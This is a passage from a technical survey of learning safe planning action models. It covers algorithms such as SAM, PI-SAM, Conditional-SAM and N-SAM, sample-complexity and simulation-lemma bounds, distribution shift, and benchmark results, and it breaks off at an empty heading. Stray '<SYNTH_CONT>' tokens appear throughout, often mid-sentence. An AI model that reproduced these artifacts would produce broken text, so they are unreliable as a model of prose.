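Dividing the first quantity by the two shares gives |A|²|F|³L²/ε⁴. In the example, each range must be about 0.0002 wide, which takes about 350 million relevant observations per range.

Collecting 7 × 10¹⁶ trajectories is sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses the slowly narrowing range for every literal, even for effects that always or never occur, where about 37,000 relevant observations would give the same width. It also has to cover the least helpful distribution of problems. Learning with random effects is therefore not necessarily hopeless, but nobody could collect that many trajectories to support a certificate. Someone who already has a record would do better to compute the ranges from it.

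### When the record has gaps

Le, Juba and Stern (2024) return to deterministic effects in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, but allow values to be missing from the record. The record still includes every action, and every value it includes is correct.

Their algorithm PI-SAM uses the two deterministic learning rules, but applies them to a literal only at steps where the record shows its value both before and after the action. Effects require both values because a single reading cannot show a change. The restriction looks too strict for preconditions, however. If a drive succeeded with the headlights off, driving does not need them on, whether or not the record shows their state afterwards.

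Suppose, though, that the headlight reading after the drive is missing and the learner deletes "headlights on" from the preconditions anyway. Its model then allows driving with the headlights off. Because the learner has seen no effect on the headlights, the model predicts that they stay off, which is wrong if driving switches them on. With full observation, the step that removes the precondition also reveals this effect. PI-SAM therefore keeps the precondition until it sees a step where the headlights are off before the drive and their state afterwards is also recorded.

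No amount of data helps if a fact is always hidden. If the record never shows whether the tank is empty, driving might require fuel, an empty tank or neither, so a safe model cannot allow driving at all. That is still better than leaving fuel out of the list of variables, which would make the model unsafe.

To guarantee that plans will usually exist, Le and colleagues assume what they call bounded concealment. Whenever an action runs while some literal that it does not need is false, the record must show that fact both before and after with probability at least η. The sufficient number of trajectories is then

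m ≥ (1/(εη))·(2 ln 3·|A||F| + ln(1/δ)),

which is the bound for full observation divided by η. If each value goes missing independently with probability α, both readings survive with probability (1−α)². The paper prints α², which would be the probability that both are missing. For ten actions and ten fluents at ε = δ = 5%, the formula gives 4,455 trajectories if nothing is hidden, 5,500 if a tenth of the values are, 17,818 if half are, and about 445,000 if nine tenths are.

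Random gaps in the record are easier to handle than gaps that depend on the fact's value. Suppose a camera at B reports the package when it is there and produces no reading otherwise. Then η is zero for that fact, because the record never shows the package's absence. After recordings that began with the package at B, the learner would never drop the needless condition that the package must be at B for the truck to leave A. Its plans would still work, but it would find few of them. Safety requires only that the values shown are correct, and η affects only how often the planner finds a plan.

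### Getting more from partial records

PI-SAM wastes a lot of information. Suppose the record contains three drives with one headlight reading each: off before the first, off after the second, and on after the third. No drive has readings both before and after, so PI-SAM learns nothing about the headlights. Yet the first drive shows that driving does not need the headlights on, the second that it does not switch them on, and the third that it does not switch them off. Le and colleagues' extended algorithm, EPI-SAM, draws such conclusions.

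EPI-SAM also handles longer gaps between observations. Suppose a door is closed, a robot presses a button and then pulls a lever, and the next observation shows the door open. EPI-SAM infers that the button or the lever opens the door, that the lever cannot close it, and that if the button closes it, the lever must open it. To test whether an action requires a literal, the algorithm sets that literal to true wherever the action ran and checks whether any set of effects fits the record. If none does, it drops the precondition. All of this takes polynomial time.

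An ordinary action model cannot express "the button or the lever opened the door". EPI-SAM therefore gives the planner a conformant planning problem, in which a single sequence of actions must reach the goal whichever possibility is true. Pressing the button and then pulling the lever is a valid plan. Pulling the lever alone is not, because the button may have been what opened the door. Reversing the order is also unsafe, because the button might close the door.

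Le and colleagues prove that if EPI-SAM's formulation leaves a problem unsolved, no safe method can solve it. The cautious learner has the same property when records are complete. However, EPI-SAM requires the planner to solve conformant problems, which are generally much harder than ordinary ones.

### Wrong readings

Wrong values can make the learner's model unsafe, whereas missing values slow the learner down. Suppose every reading has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. A true precondition holds each time the action runs, but over 1,000 runs there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one reading shows it as false. The deterministic learner deletes the precondition after one such reading, so more data makes its model less safe.

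A learner that knew the error rate could wait for seven contrary readings in 1,000 runs. Errors alone would produce that many in fewer than one in 10,000 records of that length. But then the claim that a plan's actions can run would also hold only with some probability. The claim would depend on the errors being independent, and a camera that has slipped out of position makes the same error every time.

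*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes OHCAM, a method that learns such models by choosing which actions to try, and presents it as robust to noisy observations. This robustness is useful where a failed trial does little harm, but it is weaker than a guarantee that no plan will fail.

### Conditional effects and the rare allergy

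In Mordoch and colleagues' example, the allergic reaction to flu medicine is a conditional effect because it depends on a rare blood type. The same patient would react every time, so the effect is not random, but the deterministic learner can still get it wrong. Suppose the reaction requires both the rare blood type and asthma, and the record contains one patient with only the rare blood type and another with only asthma. Neither reacts, so the learner infers that neither trait rules out the medicine. Its model then allows the medicine for a patient with both traits and predicts no reaction.

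A learner that must never be wrong has to consider every combination of traits that could trigger a reaction. In the worst case, the number of samples this takes grows exponentially with the number of traits in the combination. Mordoch and colleagues prove this using abstract facts, but their proof can be restated in medical terms. Suppose there are several medicines, each of which cures a different illness. Every patient has exactly k traits from a long list, and already has all but one of the symptoms on a second list. Some patients need no treatment. Each of the others needs one illness cured without bringing on the missing symptom. In the true world, the medicines have no side effects.

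Suppose a new patient's combination of required medicine, traits and missing symptom is not in the record. The record then also fits a second world, in which this medicine causes this symptom in anyone with these k traits, because each recorded patient took another medicine, lacked at least one of the traits, or already had the symptom, which would hide the side effect. A safe learner cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it must withhold the medicine, even though nothing else cures the illness. A successful treatment therefore justifies using the medicine again only for the same combination.

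In the proof, a fraction 4ε of the problems require a cure. To leave at most a fraction ε of all problems unsolved, the learner must have seen at least three quarters of the combinations. With ten medicines, 30 traits, 30 symptoms and k = 3, there are about 1.2 million combinations (10 × 30 × 4,060). At ε = 5%, a fifth of the trajectories involve a cure, so even if no combination came up twice, the learner would need about 4.6 million trajectories. It would need about 160 million for k = 5 and about 34 billion for k = 10.

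The lower bound applies to every algorithm that guarantees safety. Its proof uses a contrived distribution, since few real patients have 29 of 30 symptoms. So the theorem limits guarantees that must hold for all distributions, and a typical record may be far more informative than one drawn from this distribution.

### How a limit on conditions helps

Learning becomes tractable if it is known in advance that no condition involves more than k facts, for some small k. For each possible result of an action, Mordoch and colleagues' algorithm, Conditional-SAM, lists every condition of up to k facts that might trigger it. If the result is absent after the action, the algorithm removes every condition that held beforehand. If the result newly appears, it removes every condition that did not hold beforehand.

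The finished model allows an action only when all of its results are certain. A result is certain if it was already present or if none of the surviving conditions holds. It is also certain if all the surviving conditions hold and the record has shown the action producing it. Suppose k = 1, some patients have reacted to the medicine, and the only surviving explanations are the rare blood type and asthma. The model predicts a reaction for patients with both traits and no reaction for patients with neither. It does not allow the medicine for patients with only one.

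The sufficient number of trajectories is

m ≥ (1/ε)·(ln 3·|F||A| + 2 ln 2·|F||A|·(2e|F|/k)^k + ln(1/δ)),

where e is about 2.718. For a fixed k, this grows as a power of |F| instead of exponentially. The power is k + 1, however, so the numbers are still large. With ten actions, ten fluents and ε = δ = 5%, the formula gives about 153,000 trajectories for k = 1, 2.05 million for k = 2 and 16.5 million for k = 3.

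The safety proof depends on the limit k, which also reduces the data needed. Suppose someone sets k = 1 when the reaction actually requires both traits. After seeing a patient with only the rare type who does not react, the learner rules out the rare type as a cause, and it rules out asthma in the same way. The model then allows the medicine for a patient with both, as the deterministic learner's model did. Conditional-SAM also assumes that each result of an action has a single condition, which carries a similar risk. If either trait alone can cause the reaction, the learner wrongly rules out asthma when a patient without asthma reacts.

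### Numbers, and the space between observations

Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023) add quantities such as fuel and load in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*. They assume that numeric preconditions are linear inequalities, all of which must hold, and that effects are linear formulas. For example, a precondition might require fuel to be at least 5 units plus half the load.

If an action's numeric precondition is a set of linear inequalities, the states that satisfy it form a convex region, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its states. The convex hull of the recorded states in which the action ran, which is the smallest convex region containing them all, therefore lies inside the true region. The N-SAM algorithm uses this hull as the numeric precondition.

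Suppose the record has three successful drives: one with 10 units of fuel and no load, one with 30 and no load, and one with 30 and a load of 20. Their hull is a triangle. A drive with 25 units of fuel and a load of 10 falls inside it, so the model allows that drive even though it isn't in the record. A drive with 40 units and no load falls outside. A driver would allow it, but the model doesn't, because a rule against carrying more than 30 units of fuel also fits the record.

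The same three drives can reveal the effect on fuel. Suppose they ended with 5, 25 and 21 units. A linear formula for the remaining fuel has three unknown numbers: a constant, a multiplier for the starting fuel and a multiplier for the load. The three drives give the unique solution

fuel after = fuel before − 5 − 0.2 × load,

which predicts 18 units for the new drive inside the triangle.

Three drives are enough only because their points do not lie on a line. If every recorded truck had been empty, the effect of load could not be learned from even a thousand drives. Points are affinely independent when each adds a new direction, so two points must differ, three must not lie on a line, and four must not lie in a plane. With v numeric variables, N-SAM requires v + 1 affinely independent observations of an action, both to determine the v + 1 numbers in each formula and to give the hull some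 extent in every direction. N-SAM forbids the action everywhere until it has these observations.

That is stricter than safety requires. An improved version, N-SAM*, works within whatever line or plane the observations span. If every recorded truck was empty and carried between 10 and 30 units of fuel, N-SAM* allows drives with no load and fuel in that range. After a single observation, it allows the action at exactly the recorded values. The multiplier for load stays unknown, but this doesn't affect the predictions, because the load is zero wherever the model allows the drive.

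Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can allow more given the same record. Their argument is similar to the one for the cautious learner.

So plans remain safe, but there is no longer a general guarantee that the planner will find them. Mordoch and colleagues cite an earlier result that even a single linear inequality in two variables cannot be learned from successes with both guarantees. For example, suppose the fuel and load values of all drives lie on a circle. The hull of finitely many points on a circle meets the circle only at those points, so a new drive almost always falls outside it. A straight boundary could then separate the new point from all the recorded ones, so the learner must refuse the drive, however many drives it has seen.

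The difficulty goes away if each inequality involves only one variable. Suppose the learner knows that the only requirement for driving is some minimum amount of fuel. It can then allow driving with any amount at or above the lowest recorded. By the zero-failure argument, if m drives were recorded, the share of future drives that start with less is at most ln(1/δ)/m with confidence 1−δ. For ε = δ = 5%, 60 recorded drives are enough.

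Safe conditions may also not be convex. Some machines run well at low and high speeds but shake themselves apart in between, so the hull of a slow run and a fast run includes the dangerous speeds. For curved conditions that follow a formula, N-SAM can treat products and squares of the variables as extra variables. Nine variables then become 54, but the software that Mordoch and colleagues used to compute hulls can handle at most eight. In two test domains they therefore gave the learner the relevant terms, so the guarantee there also depends on that choice being correct.

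### What rounding does to the guarantee

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the learned formulas are slightly off. A plan that needs exactly 18 units of fuel at some point may then fail, so strictly speaking the model is no longer safe.

Mordoch and colleagues restore a weaker guarantee by requiring a margin. Suppose each predicted value is off by at most τ per step, and every recorded state in which an action ran lies inside the action's true limits by at least τ times the length of the longest plan. Every state in the hull then has at least that margin, so the real state still satisfies the preconditions even when the prediction has drifted. If driving requires 8 units of fuel, no recorded drive started with less than 10, and τ is 0.01, the margin of 2 units is enough for plans of up to 200 steps. The guarantee excludes goals with numeric conditions, since no margin can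 ensure that a quantity ends up exactly equal to a target.

Nobody can confirm the margin from the record, because the true limits are unknown. The calculation also assumes that errors add up, but linear effects can multiply them. If an action doubles a quantity, an error of τ at each of ten steps can grow to 1,023τ, but the margin allows for only 10τ.

### The cost of each relaxation

Each of these proofs relaxes one assumption and keeps most of the others. SAM+ requires full observation, PI-SAM requires deterministic, unconditional effects, and Conditional-SAM and N-SAM* require both full observation and deterministic effects. None of these proofs covers a truck on an icy road whose fuel gauge sometimes gives no reading. Juba and Stern leave open how to handle continuous quantities and changes that the agent does not cause.

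The table's example column uses ten actions, ten fluents and ε = δ = 5%. Each count is sufficient for every distribution that meets the stated assumptions.

| Assumption dropped | What still holds for a plan | Trajectories that suffice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It works | (1/ε)·(2 ln 3·\|A\|\|F\| + ln(1/δ)) | 4,455 |
| Effects always occur (SAM+) | Its actions can run; with confidence 1−δ, it succeeds at least as often as its worst-case figure | 4096·\|A\|²\|F\|³L²/((1−ε)⁴ε⁴) · ln(4\|F\|\|A\|/δ), with confidence 1−2δ | About 7.2 × 10¹⁶ for L = 10 |
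| The record shows every fact (PI-SAM) | It works | The number for "None", divided by η | 17,818 with half the values hidden at random |
| Effects are unconditional (Conditional-SAM) | It works, if each result has a single condition of at most k facts | (1/ε)·(ln 3·\|F\|\|A\| + 2 ln 2·\|F\|\|A\|(2e\|F\|/k)^k + ln(1/δ)) | 153,000 for k = 1; 16.5 million for k = 3 |
| Variables are yes-or-no facts (N-SAM*) | It works, apart from rounding errors | No finite number for linear conditions in general | None |

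## General limits: rare states, growing prediction error and changed conditions

Most of the sample sizes so far are enough for one particular algorithm, and a better algorithm might need fewer samples. But no algorithm can learn from few samples in an environment where what happens in one state is unrelated to what happens in the others.

### Combination locks

The door with 20 switches, which opens at only one of about a million settings, is an environment of this kind. Adding a panel of ten buttons, only one of which works, gives 2²⁰ × 10, or about 10.5 million, pairings of a setting with a button. If each pairing is equally likely to be the right one, a 90% chance of opening the door takes about 9.4 million different attempts. The order of the attempts doesn't matter, because a failure rules out only the pairing tried. Juba and Stern show that, in general, such a lock with |F| facts and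 |A| actions takes a number of trials at least proportional to 2^|F|·|A|.

They base this on Kakade's *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), in which the lock is a row of states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward one place and every other action sends it back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. With ten places and ten actions, an unlucky learner tries nine wrong actions at each place before the right one. Each mistake at place i takes i steps, including the walk from the start. The mistakes therefore take 9 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 495 steps, and the first complete run takes ten more. By joining many such rows, Kakade shows that any algorithm can need a number of steps proportional to |S|·|A|·T, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and T the length of a row. This number is modest for a small environment, but an environment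 described by |F| yes-or-no facts has 2^|F| states.

The same arithmetic applies if the hidden pairing causes an accident instead of opening a door. If the dangerous pairing is equally likely to be anywhere, nine million different clean tests still have a 14% chance of missing it. This is consistent with the zero-failure bound, which limits how often failures happen on the test distribution but doesn't rule out a dangerous state. A state that comes up on average once in 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a record of 10,000 runs.

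### What structure is worth

Juba and Stern describe the lock both as a problem of exploration, because the open state is hard to reach, and as a problem of generalisation, because an action suddenly behaves differently in one state. A recorded success solves the exploration problem, but the generalisation problem remains unless the learner knows something about the form of the rules.

The union bound shows how much that knowledge reduces the number of examples needed. If there are K candidate rules for when an action can run, (ln K + ln(1/δ))/ε independent examples are enough that, with probability at least 1−δ, every candidate that fits them all is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. With 20 facts there are 3²⁰ plain lists of preconditions. The logarithm is about 22, so 500 examples are enough at ε = δ = 5%. If any rule is possible, a rule can allow or forbid the action in each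 of the 2²⁰ states separately, so there are 2 to the power 2²⁰ candidates. The logarithm is then about 727,000, and the formula gives 14.5 million examples.

The proof overstates the jump somewhat, but most of it is real. With arbitrary rules, a safe learner can allow an action only in states where it has seen the action succeed. If all states are equally common, seeing 95% of them takes about 3.1 million examples. So the small sample sizes of the deterministic theory come from the assumption that preconditions are plain lists, and a certificate that uses those sample sizes has to state that assumption.

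### The cost of learning probabilities

Random outcomes raise the cost further, because the learner has to see each action many times in each state. Theorists usually study this with a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks for. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for slightly less, by a factor of 1 − 1/H. The number H, called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is also the largest total that a policy can earn. The learner estimates every transition probability by counting and then plans as if the estimates were exact. To come within ε of the best achievable total with probability at least 1−δ, it needs a number of sampled transitions proportional to

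|S|·|A|·H³/ε² · ln(|S||A|/δ).

The lecture notes *Sample complexity in finite MDPs* explain the cube of H using a single unknown probability. Suppose a machine earns 1 a day and survives each day with probability p. With H = 100, the machine is worth 1/(1 − 0.99p), which is 50.3 if p is 0.990 and 52.9 if p is 0.991. Estimating this value to within about 1 requires knowing p to within about 0.0004, which takes about 62,000 observed days. With H = 200 and p = 0.995, estimating the value to within about 1 takes nearly 500,000 days, eight times as many. If the allowed error ε is a fixed share of H instead of a fixed amount, two of the three powers of H cancel and the number of days grows only in proportion to H.

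Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that this many samples are enough to estimate the value of every action in every state, and claimed that no method can succeed with fewer. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the 2013 version of the lower-bound proof. They prove a lower bound of the same form for learners that decide in advance how often to sample each state and action. They also show that counting and planning achieves this rate for every ε up to H, whereas earlier proofs had extra logarithmic factors or covered only small ε.

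This settles how the required amount of data scales, but not the amount itself. For an environment with 12 states and 12 actions, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, Zurek and Chen's lower bound is about 1,200 transitions and their upper bound is about 210 billion. Both bounds have the same form, and the upper one is more than a hundred million times larger almost entirely because of constant factors. The theorems are therefore little help in deciding whether a particular data set is large enough.

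Certificates often call for a very small δ, and *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) improves the upper bounds for that case. It also proves a matching lower bound for fixed-length tasks whose dynamics can change between steps. For systems that run indefinitely, Zurek and Chen measure the shortfall in average reward per step. In one of their bounds, the diameter D replaces H³. D is the expected number of steps the best policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. If a truck can slide into a ravine and never return, D is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

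### How small errors add up

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) connected errors in single transitions to errors over whole runs. Its simulation lemma shows that if all the estimated transition probabilities are close enough to the true ones, a policy earns nearly the same reward in the model as in reality.

One can prove a simple version by imagining a run in the model and a run in the environment side by side, a technique called coupling. Suppose that for every state and action, the model and the environment differ by at most q in the probability they give to any set of next states. The two distributions then share at least 1 − q of their probability. One can therefore draw the two next states jointly, so that they are the same with probability at least 1 − q and each still follows its own distribution. Start both runs in the same state. As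 long as they have agreed so far, the policy chooses the same action in both, and they agree again with probability at least 1 − q. The probability that they agree for n steps is therefore at least

(1 − q)ⁿ.

For q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%. If a policy reaches its goal 99% of the time in such a model, the lemma guarantees only about 36% in reality (99% minus the 63% chance that the runs separate). A guaranteed 90% chance that the runs agree for all 1,000 steps requires q to be at most about 0.0001.

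A sound deterministic model avoids this decay because q is zero wherever the model allows an action, so the guaranteed agreement is 100% for any n. The cautious learner's plans can therefore be any length. High accuracy alone does not provide this guarantee.

The usual version of the lemma for discounted rewards gives a weaker result. A wrong step can change the total reward by up to H, and about H steps matter, so the error bound is about qH². With H = 1,000 and q = 0.001, the bound is about 1,000, which is uninformative because the total can't exceed 1,000 anyway. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) points out that the original bound becomes vacuous at the large discount factors common in reinforcement learning, and gives an optimally tight version. The coupling argument also improves on qH². The runs have separated by step t with probability at most 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ,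 and after that they differ by at most 1 per step, so the discounted differences add up to at most about 500. This bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because the error is exactly this large when a machine never breaks down but the model gives it a 0.001 chance of doing so each day.

Many environments recover from disturbances more easily than that machine. A truck that falls a minute behind its predicted schedule may make up the time at the next stop. If separated runs come back together with probability at least 0.1 at each step, then with q = 0.001 they are apart at any given step with probability at most about 1%, however long the run is. This bound depends on how the real environment recovers from disturbances, which needs its own evidence.

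### Actions that nobody tried

The coupling argument requires a small error in every state the run can enter. A test on held-out data measures only the average error over the states in the data, which can be small even when the error in some states is large.

Two states are enough to show this. A truck is either on the road or in a ravine, from which it cannot return. On every recorded day, the driver took the main road and earned 0.5. Nobody tried the shortcut, which may be safe and earn 1 a day, or may lead into the ravine, where the truck earns nothing from then on. The record is identical in both cases, however many days it covers, so every learner has to treat them alike. A learner that avoids the shortcut gives up half the possible earnings if the shortcut is safe, and a learner that takes it loses all future earnings if it leads into the ravine.

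Theorists rule out such cases with a concentrability condition. It requires that, for some finite number C, the fraction of time the planned policy spends on any state and action is at most C times that pair's fraction of the data. If the model's average error on the data is q, its average error along the policy's path is then at most Cq. Over n steps, the real run departs from the predicted one with probability at most nCq. With C = 5, q = 0.001 and n = 20, that bound is 10%. No finite C exists for a policy that takes the shortcut, because the shortcut never appears in the data.

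This condition describes data that someone already has, and says nothing about how to collect data that meet it. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens when people must choose the data-collecting policy in advance, as they may have to in healthcare or driving, where stakeholders want to approve it first. Even with the best such choice, the number of episodes needed is proportional to

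|A|^min(|S|−1, H)/ε²,

where H is now the fixed length of an episode. They also prove that nearly this many are enough.

The proof uses a row of states much like Kakade's lock. In each state, any data-collecting policy picks some action with probability at most 1/|A|, and the proof makes that action the one that leads forward. With ten actions and ten places, a recorded episode has at most a one in ten billion chance of reaching the uncertain reward at the end. A learner that chose its actions as it went would find the way through in at most 505 steps, by the earlier count for the lock.

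Xiao and colleagues show that starting from a near-optimal policy does not help. Stern and Juba's guarantee avoids this exponential number because it covers only the kinds of problems that the source of the record could solve. Xiao and colleagues find a similar advantage in benchmarks for learning from fixed data, where promising results almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider such data unrealistic.

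### Why planners find a model's errors

A planner chooses the plan with the best predicted result, so it favours plans that the model overrates. In a simple example, 1,000 plans each succeed half the time, and the model's estimates of their success rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The plan that looks best will have a predicted success rate of about 66%, although its true rate is 50%. With a million such plans, the best prediction rises to about 74%. Using more computing power to compare more plans therefore makes the prediction for the chosen plan less trustworthy.

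Real models also tend to make their largest errors where data are scarce, which leads the search for a better plan away from the recorded states. Planning for the worst case, as SAM+ does, counteracts this by giving a low value to actions with few observations. But such pessimism can't supply the missing information, and Xiao and colleagues don't expect it to have a major advantage over ordinary planning in the worst case.

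In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) train the model on the states that the planner's own policies visit. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and adds the results to a data set that also includes runs from a fixed exploration policy. It then refits the model and plans again.

Their guarantee compares the planned policy with any rival policy. The planned policy's real total reward is at least its predicted total minus the model's error on the states it visits. If planning is exact, its predicted total is at least as high as the rival's, since otherwise the planner would have chosen the rival. The rival's predicted total is at least its real total minus the model's error on the states the rival visits. So the planned policy can fall short of the rival by at most the sum of the two errors.

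With a fixed record, the main danger is model error in the states the planned policy visits, because nobody knows which states those are until the planner has a model. Ross and Bagnell's loop collects data in those states. The exploration data then need to cover the states visited by the good policy used for comparison, but not every state that a planner using a poor model might reach. The guarantee applies to the best of the policies produced over the rounds, and it requires the class to contain a model that predicts all the collected data well, though not a perfect one.

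The drawback is that the agent has to run policies based on models that are still wrong. Where that is unacceptable, the remaining option is to keep the planner within the recorded states, though it may then miss plans that lie outside them.

### When the old data no longer fit

The results so far assume that the environment that produced the data is also the one in which the agent acts. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, bound the error of a classifier that moves from one set of conditions to another. Applied to a model that predicts whether an action will succeed, their bound is

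error in the new conditions ≤ error in the old conditions + D + λ.

D, which earlier meant the diameter, here means the largest change, over all pairs of models in the class, in how often the two disagree. The term λ is the smallest sum of old and new errors that any single model in the class can achieve.

The proof compares the learned model h with h*, the model that achieves λ. In the new conditions, h can err only where h* errs or where the two disagree. They disagree at most D more often than in the old conditions, where they disagree only if at least one of them errs. The error of h in the new conditions is therefore at most the sum of its old error, D, and the errors of h* in the old and new conditions, which add up to λ.

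We can estimate D from a list of upcoming deliveries without knowing their outcomes, but to estimate λ we need outcomes from the new conditions, which nobody has before deployment. Suppose that one drive in ten goes from B to C, and that the bridge between them closes. The requests look the same as before, so D is zero. But any model must be wrong about those drives either before or after the closure, so λ is at least 10%. A model that used to err 1% of the time could now err 11% of the time, and we could not tell from the list of deliveries.

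### Refusing to predict

A model can also abstain when conditions look unfamiliar. The cautious learner does this whenever it forbids an action that might well have worked. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for classifiers that tolerates a small error rate. Its algorithm takes labelled training cases and a batch of unlabelled new cases, which an adversary may have chosen. It fits a model, then looks for a second model in the class that agrees with the first on the training cases but disagrees on many of the new ones. The algorithm abstains on the cases where the two disagree and repeats the search until no such second model remains.

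With n cases of each kind, the algorithm then gets at most a share of about √(d/n) of the new cases wrong, and it would refuse at most about the same share of cases from the old distribution, both up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of models is. Nothing limits the share of new cases that the algorithm refuses, and after a large shift it may refuse all of them.

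Tolerating a few errors can make a model much more useful. In the earlier example of fuel and load values on a circle, a learner that must never be wrong refuses almost every new drive. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm would refuse few drives from the old distribution, because a straight boundary with all the recorded drives on one side can cut off only a short stretch of the circle. Its error rate is low, but the user can no longer be certain that every permitted drive will succeed.

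The algorithm assumes that the rule connecting cases to outcomes stays the same. It protects against unfamiliar requests, but not against familiar ones whose outcomes have changed, such as a drive over a bridge that has since closed. Conformal methods, which use held-out data to put error bars on predictions, have a similar weakness.

### Changes in goals, visited states and dynamics

"Distribution shift" can refer to any of three changes, and they damage different guarantees.

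| What changes | Plans from a sound deterministic model | Finding plans for most solvable problems | SAM+'s worst-case success figures | Average error measured on old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Still work | No longer guaranteed | Still valid | May not apply, if the new goals lead to other states |
| Visited states | Still work | No longer guaranteed | Still valid, but may be low | Can grow by the factor C, or without limit |
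| Dynamics | May fail | No longer guaranteed | May be wrong | May be wrong |

An estimated MDP may also be less reliable for goals that someone chooses after looking at the data. Kakade points out that a learner can find a near-optimal policy with far fewer samples than it would need to estimate all |S|²·|A| transition probabilities well. For any one goal, the errors in a rough model largely cancel out. They also do so for k goals at once, if the learner has about ln k times as many samples and nobody looked at the data before choosing the goals. A goal chosen afterwards may depend on the very estimates that are wrong. If a goal is a set of states to reach, there are 2^|S| possible goals, and covering them all in advance multiplies the number of samples in Kakade's proof by about |S|. SAM+ avoids this difficulty by bounding the probability of every effect at once, which is one reason it needs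 so much data.

A change in which states the agent visits weakens claims based on average accuracy more than other claims. The model may be as accurate as before in the old states while the agent spends its time in new ones.

A change in dynamics can invalidate every column of the table. If the change is small, the coupling argument limits its effect, with the old environment treated as the model. If each step's outcome probabilities shift by at most q, a policy's chance of success over n steps drops by at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, an extra puncture risk of 0.1% per drive lowers the chance of success over 20 drives by at most 2 percentage points. A certificate could state such a tolerance, but nobody can tell from the old record whether the environment will stay within it. An unreported change, such as a bridge closure, may be discovered only when a truck cannot cross.

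## Experiments on planning benchmarks

Researchers usually test learned action models on domains from the International Planning Competition (IPC), a contest for planning programs. Each domain is a small world, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, with rules written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A generator produces random problems, a planner solves them using the true rules, and the learner receives the resulting trajectories without the rules. Researchers can then compare the learned model with the true one.

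In these tests, the assumptions behind the soundness proofs hold by construction. The simulated world is deterministic, the recorded values are correct unless the experimenters add noise, and the learner considers a class of rules that includes the true ones, because rules in the same language generated the data. If every plan from a sound learner runs, this confirms that the software implements the algorithm correctly, but it is no evidence that a warehouse or a hospital meets the assumptions. The experiments are more informative about how much a sound model allows after a given amount of data, and how often less cautious learners go wrong.

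### The true model from one or two trajectories

Juba and colleagues tested their lifted learner, SAM, on twelve IPC domains. They chose only domains in which each parameter of an action stands for a different object, as their simpler algorithm requires. They gave the learner one recorded step at a time and stopped when its model was equivalent to the true one. They compared it with FAMA, a learner without a safety guarantee that searches for a model that fits the record by solving a planning problem.

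Both learners recovered the true model every time. SAM needed two trajectories in the Parking domain and one in each of the other eleven. The table shows the largest problems in six of the domains.

| Domain | SAM: trajectories (steps) | FAMA: trajectories (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 14 blocks | 1 (42) | 2 (72) |
| Floortile, 5 × 4 floor | 1 (16) | 2 (52) |
| Parking, 14 cars | 2 (72) | 3 (98) |
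| Satellite, 15 directions | 1 (26) | 1 (34) |
| Sokoban, 9 × 9 grid | 1 (8) | 1 (10) |
| Sliding puzzle, 24 tiles | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |

The experimenters knew when to stop adding data because they had the true model, which a user would not have. Extra data does not make SAM's model worse, because the model never changes once it is correct. FAMA, however, can add a wrong precondition or drop a correct one as it processes more steps.

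### Why the bound is so much larger

The Blocks domain is small enough to show where the gap between theory and practice comes from. A robot hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. Five kinds of fact describe a state: one block is on another, a block is on the table, a block is clear, the hand holds a block, and the hand is empty. In the formula for lifted actions, S is then 32: five for each of the two actions with one block and eleven for each of the two with two blocks. At ε = δ = 5%, the formula requires

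20 × (2 ln 3 × 32 + ln 20) ≈ 1,467 trajectories.

SAM needed one trajectory, with between 13 and 42 steps.

Most of the 1,467 comes from the size of the model class. The proof allows for 3⁶⁴ possible models, about 3 × 10³⁰, because it treats every fact as independent of the others. In the actual domain, however, a held block is never on the table, and a block with another on top is never clear. Because of such regularities, running an action once reveals almost everything about it. After one stacking or unstacking step, the only needless precondition that can still block a useful plan is whether the lower block stands on the table or on another block. Six well-chosen steps are therefore enough to learn the whole domain: one pick-up, one put-down, and two each of stacking and unstacking.

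Someone who knew these regularities in advance could prove that far fewer trajectories are enough. There are four cases for stacking: the learner has never seen it, has seen it only with the lower block on the table, only with that block off the table, or both ways. Unstacking also has four cases, and picking up and putting down have two each, so there are 64 possible learned models. The number of trajectories required falls to (ln 64 + ln 20)/0.05, or 144 after rounding up.

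The rest of the gap, from 144 down to one, comes from the distribution of problems. The bound must hold even if only one problem in twenty involves stacking onto a block that is itself off the table. In that case, it takes 59 trajectories to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Randomly generated block problems involve towers of all heights, so a single plan usually includes stacking both onto blocks on the table and onto blocks off it. The bound also doesn't count the steps within a trajectory as separate observations, because they may all be alike.

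Aineto and Scala found the same lack of novelty in the original versions of four IPC domains, where almost no new kinds of successful step appeared after the second problem. To make learning harder, they added extra parameters to the actions, so that the learner had to consider facts about more objects. This raised the number of distinct steps by a factor of 10 to 30. Learning from one or two trajectories thus depends partly on whoever wrote the domain having already decided which objects each action concerns.

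### Results with hidden facts

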